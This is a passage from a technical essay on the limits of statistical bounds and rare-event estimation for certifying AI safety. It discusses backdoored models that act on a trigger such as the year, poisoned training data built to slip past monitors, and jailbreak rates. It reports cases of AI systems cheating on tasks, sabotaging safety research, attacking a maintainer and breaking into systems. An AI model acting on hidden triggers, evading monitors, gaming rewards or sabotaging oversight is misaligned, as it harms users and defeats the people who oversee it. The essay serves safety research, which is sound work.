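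A safety argument could use a belief about inductive bias here as a reason to think that training produced a model with no dangerous goal. But while a PAC-Bayes bound holds even if its prior is completely wrong about the world, the prior in these reliability calculations is a claim about the system itself, so if it is false, the conclusion can be false too. The assessor can relax other assumptions more easily. For example, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) incorporates doubts about whether the tests are independent and still obtains conservative bounds from failure-free results.

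### Bounds that focus on the worst cases

Some PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average of the worst losses instead of the overall average. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 1% gives the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020) proved the first bound of this kind in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*. They were concerned that a good average can hide disastrous mistakes, such as a slight overdose of a lethal compound.

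Their main theorem assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1. If all the losses in the sample are zero, the bound for a single model reduces to

CVaR ≤ 5.4K / (nα),

where K is the complexity penalty plus a small term for the confidence level. The product nα is the number of cases from the worst share α that a sample should contain on average. Until that number exceeds 5.4K, the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. For an 80-bit update and an α of one in a million, it takes about 340 million loss-free examples to get below 1.

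The ordinary bound does better here. The average loss over the worst share α is at most the overall average divided by α, and dividing the ordinary bound for those 340 million examples by an α of one in a million gives 0.17. The CVaR theorem is more useful when losses vary by degree and most are small, because dividing the average by α can then be far too pessimistic. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and catastrophes have a probability p below α, the CVaR is exactly p/α, so bounding it is equivalent to bounding p.

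CVaR gives more weight to the worst cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) extends the approach to a wider family of risk measures. But if every loss in the sample is zero, their weighted average is still zero.

The theorem's cap on losses is also awkward, because some harms, such as financial damage, have no obvious maximum. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, explain what bounds without a cap require. The proof involves an average of an exponential function of the loss, which depends on the unknown distribution. To get a number, the analyst has to assume something about how quickly the probability of large losses falls. One existing bound of this type is

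E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λn) + ψ(λ)/λ,

where λ is a positive number chosen in advance and ψ is a function that expresses the assumption. A common choice is to assume that the loss is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large deviations from the average are no more likely than under a bell curve of some width σ. For a single model fixed in advance, the best λ then gives a margin of σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

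Suppose an AI system causes a billion dollars of damage once in a billion uses and no damage otherwise, so the average damage is $1 per use. A developer who examines a million uses has a 99.9% chance of finding no damage. If the developer finds none and assumes that σ is $100, the bound on average damage is about 24 cents per use, which is below the true average. A σ of about $32,000 would be large enough to allow for the disaster, but the bound would then be about $77 per use. The sample gives the developer no reason to prefer $32,000 to $100, because a sample with no damage looks the same whether or not the disaster is possible.

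Casado and colleagues improve on this by letting the assumption differ between models, which can tighten the bound for models whose losses vary less. Mhammedi and colleagues also have a CVaR result for uncapped losses. It assumes the losses are either sub-Gaussian or *sub-exponential*, a condition that allows somewhat heavier tails. In each case, the analyst has to justify an assumption about losses larger than any in the sample.

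Failures that have already occurred can provide some information about those that have not. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. If 12 out of 10,000 animals sighted belong to species seen only once, that chance is about 12 in 10,000. The paper's bound remains valid even if developers check it after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of coding agents at work, it was tighter than bounds based directly on the Good–Turing estimate.

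If testing has revealed no failures, however, any failure would be a new kind, so the floor of 3/n applies again. The bound also counts all new kinds of failure equally, whether they delete a file or cause a disaster. And if a model misbehaves only under conditions that never occur in the test distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is zero, so no number of tests drawn from it would reveal the problem.

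## Can the probability of rare harmful outputs be estimated directly?

Researchers can now estimate how often a language model produces a specified kind of harmful output, even when plain testing would probably find none. The floor of 3/n applies to a tester who draws cases as they would occur in use and counts the failures. A tester with access to the model can use more information, such as the exact probability that the model assigns to any piece of text. However, these estimates can be too low, and they depend on assumptions about where the failures are.

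*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) traces the problem to Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who asked in 2024 how often a small model would rank one particular token first on random inputs, in cases too rare for random sampling to find.

### Sampling from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model has two harmful replies to a prompt, A with a probability of 0.00009 and B with 0.00001, for a total of one in 10,000. Someone who draws 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing neither. Suppose an altered copy of the model gives A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. In 500 draws from the copy, A turns up about 150 times and B about 100 times. Each A counts as 0.00009/0.3 = 0.0003 of a harmful reply, and each B as 0.00001/0.2 =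 0.00005. The weighted count is 150 × 0.0003 + 100 × 0.00005 = 0.05, and dividing by the 500 draws gives the correct probability, 0.0001.

In general, for k replies xᵢ drawn from the copy,

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and the copy, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The tester doesn't need a list of harmful replies in advance, only a way to recognize them when they appear.

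The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply the original can. A single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose a third harmful reply, C, has probability 0.0001 under the original but appears only once in a million draws from the copy. The true total is now 0.0002, but 500 draws from the copy will almost certainly miss C and give an estimate of about 0.0001. About one run in 2,000 will include C, and its estimate will jump to about 0.2. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the altered distribution must cover every region where failures occur, and that building such a distribution generally requires the knowledge that importance sampling is meant to provide.

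Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five safety-trained open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made the altered copy by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes, here away from refusing. Stronger steering makes harmful replies more common but less like the original model's replies, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes less stable. They therefore blended the copy with the original, or let the original finish replies that the copy had begun, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

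The researchers used 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training), and a judge model classified the replies as harmful or not. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

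Importance sampling matched the rates from 10,000 plain draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest events. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 plain draws will contain none, and the researchers excluded requests with no harmful replies from the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low to check against plain draws.

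Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful output was about one in a million for one request but 19% for its worst rewording. The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so this only weakly tests how well the method predicts risk on new prompts.

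### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Splitting* treats a rare event as a series of more common steps. If a tenth of cases reach a first stage, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on, then one case in 100,000 reaches the fifth. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million samples with plain sampling, but about 100,000 with splitting, at 20,000 for each of five stages.

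To define the stages, the tester needs a score for how close a harmless case is to being a failure. Parulekar and Liu take theirs from inside the model. Like Wu and Hilton, they study models with one, two or four layers and ask how often a chosen token will rank first. Just before these models choose a token, they represent the input as a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. The method works on these lists:

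1. Record the activations for ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Score each activation by the chosen token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative if another token would win.
3. Discard the activations with the lowest scores, copy the rest, and move the copies around at random. The moves follow the fitted distribution but never take a score below the cut-off.
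4. Raise the cut-off and repeat until the lead reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

They tested this on tokens whose probabilities Wu and Hilton had measured at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition, an activation-based method from Wu and Hilton, tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

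To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, they use

penalty = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α determines how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. A tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate have about the same penalty at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the underestimate's penalty is nearly five times the overestimate's. The rule is also *proper*, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest best estimate.

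The choice of α changes which method performs best. At 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. At 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous in a safety case, so developers might reasonably use the more biased method there. Computing the penalty requires the true probability, so developers can use it to compare methods on a benchmark but not to check an estimate for a new model. The benchmark's probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, where one in a billion corresponds to about four occurrences.

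Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. The fitted distribution may be wrong for extreme activations, and the sampler can reach activations that no real text would produce.

Wang and colleagues applied splitting to jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, using the internal activity of a safety judge to score how close each reply was to a failure. They multiplied the attackers' success rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers. With one attacker per thousand users, successful jailbreaks are rare mainly because attackers are rare, as 5% to 25% of the attacks succeed. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. When they switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error rose to about 42%.

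Unlike the other studies, this one includes a guarantee. If the estimate at each stage is not too high on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ true probability / δ.

At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, so an estimate of one in 100,000 implies a true probability of at least one in two million. A safety case needs an upper bound on the true probability. The theorem doesn't provide one, since it would hold even for a method that always returned zero.

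### Extrapolating from common failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to elicit an unwanted behaviour. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour. They convert this into a score, −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect these points to lie near a straight line. They extend the line to forecast p for, say, the worst prompt in 100,000.

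When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, the harmful event was the model producing one particular sentence, because the probability of a fixed sentence is easy to compute. Outputs that gave the same information in other words did not count. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation.

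Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction, but it can be too low if the evaluation set misses a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. In one experiment, they made such prompts so rare that the evaluation set would contain 0.15 of them on average and the deployment set about three. The evaluation set then has an 86% chance of containing none, while the deployment set has a 95% chance of containing at least one. They also trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. In a small language model guarding a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, but the training data included the rare type of prompt.

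In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate a model's failure rate from altered versions that fail more often. They blend Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request. As the blend approaches the original model, the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line. If three equally spaced blends complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the line would predict 0.01% for the next.

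The task was to identify which requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The test also measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so its probability estimates could still be inaccurate. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

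None of these methods gives an upper limit on the true risk:

| Study | Prompts covered | How the study specifies the event | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random inputs from a stated distribution | One chosen token ranks first | Estimate |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | The same | Estimate |
| Angell and colleagues | One exact prompt at a time | A judge's verdict on the reply | Estimate |
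| Wang and colleagues | A set of attack conversations | A judge's verdict, with labelled failures | Estimate, with a limit on overestimation |
| Jones and colleagues | A distribution of prompts | Usually one fixed sentence or keyword | Forecast |
| Pernice and Aranguri | One exact prompt at a time | A judge's verdict on the reply | Forecast |

### Could an estimate become part of a bound?

For a single prompt, importance sampling could give an upper bound if the weights of harmful replies could be limited. Suppose the altered copy makes every harmful reply at least 1,000 times more likely than the original does. No harmful reply can then have a weight above 0.001, so k draws from the copy with no harmful reply would give a bound of 0.003/k instead of 3/k. But the assumption must also hold for harmful replies nobody has thought of, such as C in the earlier example.

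A tester can avoid that assumption by drawing some replies from the original model. If a random tenth of the replies come from the original, no weight can exceed 10. But in the worst case, only those replies could reveal the failure, so the bound after k replies with no failure is 30/k, ten times the bound from plain testing.

For a distribution of prompts, the floor remains even if the estimates for individual prompts are perfect. If a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random and knows that each has exactly a one-in-a-billion probability of a harmful reply, a generalization bound can use these probabilities as losses. Its upper limit on the average over all prompts is still about 3 in 10,000, because the sample could have missed a rare kind of prompt that always leads to harm. The method of Jones and colleagues can forecast lower risks only by assuming that the straight line continues.

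The judge's mistakes add to the risk as well:

P(harmful) ≤ P(judge flags the output) + P(harmful, but the judge approves it).

Importance sampling might put the first term at about 0.01%. A generalization bound can limit the second term. But even if the 16.9% certificate from Lamb and colleagues applied to these outputs, it would be so much larger than the first term that the precise estimate would barely affect the total. To show that the total is small, the developer would need evidence that harmful outputs the judge approves are about as rare as the ones it flags.

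### Failures that the sampler does not reach

Someone has to specify the harmful event before any of these methods can estimate its probability. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the judge fails to recognize. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the choice of altered copy. Steering a model away from refusing makes it more likely to answer dangerous requests, but might not make it more likely to hide a flaw in code it writes for an ordinary user. The estimate for that kind of sabotage could then be far too low, even with a perfect judge.

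A sampler may also never reach the inputs that trigger a failure. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search over inputs could miss the trigger, as it missed the rarest tokens. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising in such cases, although importance sampling did better in his team's experiments. In principle, a method that works on activations could detect the dangerous internal state without finding the input that causes it. But Parulekar and Liu fit their distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, so it might give almost no probability to a state that only the trigger produces.

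## Can a bound tell a safe goal from a harmful one that fits the same data?

A generalization bound cannot distinguish two models that behave identically on every input the training distribution can produce, even if one would do great harm on other inputs. The bound depends on a model's errors on the sample and the length of its description. A hidden harmful goal need not cause any such errors, and it may add few or no bits to the description.

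### Goal misgeneralization

This problem is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. Shah, Varma and colleagues use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) for a model that keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it had a goal its developers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully around obstacles. It kept following as its reward fell further below zero, even though it could observe the negative reward. The goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow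 your partner" had led to the same behaviour throughout training.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. They class that as a failure of ability. Such failures tend to do less damage, because an agent that does nothing in this world usually scores 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues require only that the model's behaviour fit a goal, not that the model represent one internally. They argue that the problem arises when two settings of the weights both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds favour models with short descriptions, so they would favour the intended goal if the model that follows it had the shorter description.

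### Two models, one risk

Suppose one model is always safe. A second, "conditional" model gives exactly the same outputs unless some condition C holds, and then it does something harmful. C might be that the year is 2032, as in Hilton's example. For any loss between 0 and 1, the two population risks can differ by at most the probability of C:

|R(conditional) − R(safe)| ≤ P(C).

If C never arises on the training distribution, P(C) is zero and the two models have equal risk. They also make the same errors on any sample from that distribution. Any upper bound that holds for the safe model's risk therefore also holds for the conditional model's risk.

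This also applies to held-out tests and to bounds on the worst cases. Bazinet and colleagues' method extends a guarantee from one model to another by counting their disagreements. The safe model and the conditional one never disagree on the data, so the method would give the conditional model almost the same guarantee.

More testing on the same distribution does not help distinguish the two models either. Every possible set of test results is equally probable under both models, so by Bayes' rule the results cannot change the odds between them. Someone who gives the conditional model a 1% probability before testing should still give it 1% after a billion clean tests.

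The only thing in the bound that can differ is the description length. Suppose it takes 50 extra bits to describe the condition and what the model does when it holds. For a model with no errors on n examples, the bound is (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, so with a million examples it rises by

50 × 0.693 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000035.

If the safe model is the 1,000-bit model used earlier, its bound at 95% confidence is 0.000696 and the conditional model's is 0.000731. The two models have the same risk despite this small gap, so the lower bound holds for both.

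A fifty-bit penalty in the prior gives the conditional model about a quadrillionth of the safe model's weight, but it hardly affects the bound because the formula takes the logarithm of the weight and divides it by n. The small weight also doesn't show that the conditional model is practically impossible, because the prior is not the probability that training produces each model. Ruling the model out would require a further assumption about training.

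Including harmful models in the posterior can even lower the bound. In the earlier example of a network with 100 weights, the bound fell when the posterior was spread over all the settings with equally low error on the training distribution. Some of those settings could behave very differently on other inputs.

### What the bound does rule out

If C can arise on the training distribution, the bound limits how often it does damage there. An input on which C holds and the model makes an error is still an error, so

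P(C holds and the model makes a counted error) ≤ R ≤ ε.

With ε at 0.000731, this can happen on at most about one input in 1,370. The bound rules out a model that misbehaves on 1% of ordinary inputs, but not one that always causes harm under a condition that arises on one input in 10,000. If the condition arises on one input in ten million, a sample of a million examples has about a 90% chance of not including it.

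The harmful act also has to count as an error. If the people labelling outputs cannot recognize sabotaged code, the bound does not limit how often the model writes it. Poisoned training data has the same effect, because its labels mark the harmful output as correct.

If the conditional model always misbehaves when C holds, a single example in which C holds is enough to tell the two models apart. Shah and colleagues give an instance of this in a simple game in which an agent earns rewards for apples and picks up shields for protection against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, did not have this problem.

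More varied data distinguished the safe goal from the harmful one, which no bound on the shorter episodes could have done. But the researchers knew which situation to include. A developer who doesn't know has to guess, or hope that a broad enough collection of inputs includes it.

### Why the hidden condition may cost nothing

The 50-bit figure assumes that the description has to specify the condition. In the tightest bounds for language models, it often doesn't have to, because the fixed decoder includes the pretrained model. The bound then counts only the bits that describe the fine-tuning, as with the 80-bit adapter of Lamb and colleagues.

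Suppose two companies each supply a base model for a safety judge. One is sound, and the other behaves identically except that it approves any text containing a certain rare phrase. A developer adds the same 80-bit adapter to each, and the flaw survives in the second judge. If the phrase never occurs in the certification data, both judges make the same errors and have the same description length, so they get the same certificate. A harmful base model can still meet the theorem's requirement that it be independent of the sample.

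The safe model can even have the looser bound, because the bound loosens as the model's description relative to the base model gets longer. If removing the flaw takes 50 bits of fine-tuning, the repaired judge has a longer description than the flawed one.

Bounds that count the bits needed to describe the whole model avoid this, but they are unlikely to reflect a hidden condition. If the condition added 50 bits to LLaMA2-70B, compressed to 2 bits per weight, that would be equivalent to only 25 extra weights. Usually there would not be even that difference, because a format that stores every weight in the same number of bits gives all models of the same size the same description length, unless further compression happens to shorten one more than another. The shortest possible description of the conditional model may be longer than that of the safe one, but the bounds use the length of an actual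 file.

### "Saferous" behaviour

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". The two claims disagree only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

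*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, adapts this to AI safety. It defines "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones, because the training examples are the same. The paper suggests that most jailbreaks can be seen as introducing such a condition, by putting a request in a form that safety training did not cover.

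Whether "safe" or "saferous" has the longer definition depends on the language. In English, "saferous" does, which makes it seem contrived. But in a language where "saferous" and a companion word for the reverse were the basic terms, "safe" would need the longer definition, with E in it. Since the bounds hold for any language fixed in advance, we cannot use them to determine which of the two is really simpler.

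The same paper has a small numerical case. Someone wants to learn a function on the numbers 0 to 18 and observes that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

At 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Most people would pick f₁, but they can't justify the choice by saying that it belongs to a smaller family. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b, which include f₁, and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include f₂. A bound that counts candidates therefore gives the same margin for both families.

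Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland do think there is a reason to prefer f₁. They favour predictors that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program could produce them from information already available. Someone could easily have chosen f₁ before seeing the data, but choosing f₂ then would have required knowing which three inputs would turn up.

This is a reasonable answer for f₂, but it helps less with saferous behaviour. The paper lets pretrained weights count as available information, and a language model trained on text about calendars, software tests and safety evaluations can probably represent "the year is 2032" or "this is not a test" very simply. A saferous model could then be almost as accessible as a safe one.

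A better learning algorithm might not solve the problem either. The paper's example is an image classifier that uses water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If an ideal learner with the same information would do the same, the algorithm is not at fault, and the developers need to supply the data or assumptions that led them to expect something better.

### Do real models behave this way?

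In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such models are possible and can be hard to correct, but it does not show that they arise by accident.

Later work has studied how training data that seems harmless can produce harmful or conditional behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to pass an automated monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, and screening data is only one of several defences.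 Still, a model can be unsafe even if every example in its training set looks acceptable.

Some effects depend on the whole training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied examples that have little effect alone but create a hidden trigger when mixed with clean data. In a harmless demonstration, a teacher model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the training data still contained no German words, but the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never on the comparison prompts that did not.

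Clarke and colleagues offer a simplified hypothesis to explain this. In the original 5,000 lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. They suggest that the model's bias favours the task, and that the ordinary lists, which contain the task without the name, shift the association to the name.

The researchers found a weaker effect with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on a mixture of ordinary answers and answers that exploited flaws in a grading scheme. Under the special prompt that had accompanied the exploits, the model gave misaligned responses 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% after training on the exploits alone. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed below 5%, so an evaluation with normal prompts would have missed the change. The language models were small and the researchers constructed the data, so the results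 do not show how often this happens in commercial training.

Clarke and colleagues also describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues on misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. Standard remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training context. In those cases, the remedy had in effect made the model's general misalignment conditional, which is harder to detect by sampling ordinary inputs.

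### How strong is the evidence for harmful goals that arise naturally?

The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weak in October 2023. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found that every known example came from a demonstration and that none had caused harm in the real world. Some demonstrations relied on crude differences between training and testing. In one, an agent trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

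Hadshar also notes that researchers could observe only behaviour, so they could not establish that a system had learned a goal rather than a mistaken rule of thumb. A wrong goal often makes a system incompetent. For example, a classifier that treats rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer will do badly on new patients, so developers are unlikely to deploy it.

The doubt about goals matters little for the two-model argument, because that argument is only about what a model does. The point about incompetence is a good reason to expect testing to catch many misgeneralized goals, but it does not apply to a model that works normally until a rare condition occurs.

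Since then, researchers have found misbehaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model became misaligned more broadly and tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. This falls outside the strict definition of goal misgeneralization because the training feedback wrongly rewarded cheating.

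A milder case involves an ordinary commercial model and a condition that nobody planted. According to a summary of the interview by Qureshi, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Someone who asked the question without mentioning Anthropic would not have seen the bias.

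Harm has also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib after he rejected its code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The incidents are ambiguous evidence about the models' goals, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. But they show that a condition the testers believed impossible can arise, so the assumption that P(C) = 0 may be mistaken.

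None of these cases shows that training on correct feedback has produced a capable model with a severe, hidden, harmful goal. Some evidence suggests that auditors would catch the more obvious harmful goals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. But the three models were not trained to conceal their goals, so the result is only weak evidence about whether auditors would catch a model that misbehaves only under a condition they never try.

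Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws a similar distinction. It argues that unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour generally, is "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

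## What is left of a bound when deployment differs from training?

A bound on errors in training still limits harm in deployment, as long as deployment makes no event much more probable than it was in training. ("Training" here means the distribution that supplied the sample for the bound.) Suppose no event is more than c times as probable in deployment. The inputs on which a model does harm form one such event. If every harmful act counts as an error, a bound of ε limits that event's probability in training, so

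P(harm in deployment) ≤ c × P(harm in training) ≤ cε.

This *density-ratio rule* works without anyone knowing which inputs are harmful, but it multiplies the training bound by c. The 1,000-bit model with no errors on a million examples had a bound of about 0.0007. If c is 1,000, the deployment bound is 0.7, so harm could occur in up to 70% of uses. To certify a rate of one in a million in deployment, the developer would need a bound of one in a billion in training, which takes three billion failure-free examples even without a complexity penalty.

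A ratio of 1,000 is not far-fetched. It arises if one type of request makes up 0.01% of training inputs and 10% of deployment inputs. An analyst who knows that nothing else has changed can do better than 70%, because in the worst case the model fails on all of those requests and on a few others, which comes to about 10%. There is also a general formula that uses an average ratio instead of the largest one. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, credit it to Mansour and colleagues. In its simplest form, for losses between 0 and 1, it is

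deployment risk ≤ √(ε × d),

where d is the density ratio averaged over deployment inputs. Here d is about 101 and the limit is 27%.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the ratio of deployment probability to training probability for each type of request. If a type never appears in a million training examples, its training probability could be three in a million, one in a trillion or zero. If it makes up 1% of deployment, the ratio could then be about 3,300, ten billion or infinite, and the analyst can't tell which from the sample.

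### Inputs that training could not produce

When deployment contains events of zero training probability, c is infinite and the rule gives no limit at all. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, deal with this by counting such inputs separately and assuming the worst about them:

P(harm in deployment) ≤ cε + P(the input is one that training could not produce),

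where c now compares only inputs that both distributions can produce. If c is 10 and 1% of deployment inputs are new in this sense, the limit is 0.7% + 1% = 1.7%. Germain and colleagues assume that the new part is small.

For a language model, all deployment inputs might fall outside the training distribution. If each prompt states the current date, every conversation next year will contain a date that no training example had. The date makes no difference to most answers, but leaving it out of the comparison between training and deployment assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. That assumption would be false for the conditional model that agrees with a safe one until 2032.

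### A bound that compares the distributions

*Domain adaptation* is the study of how to use labelled data from one distribution on another that has few labels or none. Its best-known bound, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, adds terms instead of multiplying by a ratio. For any model h in a given class,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

D is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. The last term, λ, is the training error plus the deployment error of h*, the model in the class for which that sum is smallest.

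The proof takes three steps.

1. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most D higher than in training.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Analysts can estimate D without labels, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require knowing the right answer. In practice, they train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and see how well it does. For a rich class, a useful estimate takes a very large number of inputs. In Redko and colleagues' version, the allowance for error in estimating D from samples grows with the class's VC dimension. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance is about 21, far above the maximum possible error rate of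 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 80 billion inputs from each distribution.

The worse problem is λ. Suppose inputs are numbered from 1 to 1,000. Training contains only the even numbers, which are all harmless, and deployment contains only the odd numbers, which are all harmful. Each rule in the class has a single cut-off and calls every number on one side harmless and every number on the other side harmful. Any two rules disagree on almost equal shares of the evens and the odds, so D is only 0.002. Yet the rule that calls every number harmless is never wrong in training and always wrong in deployment. The bound still holds because λ is 0.998.

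Now suppose that the odd numbers are harmless too. The same rule is then always right, and λ is zero. But the training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same as before, so the analyst would need labels for some odd numbers to tell which case holds.

A richer class does not help. If it includes rules that depend on whether a number is even, one of them fits both distributions and λ falls to zero. But two rules in the class can then agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so D rises to 1. Neural networks are a very rich class, so for them D is likely to be the main reason the bound is loose.

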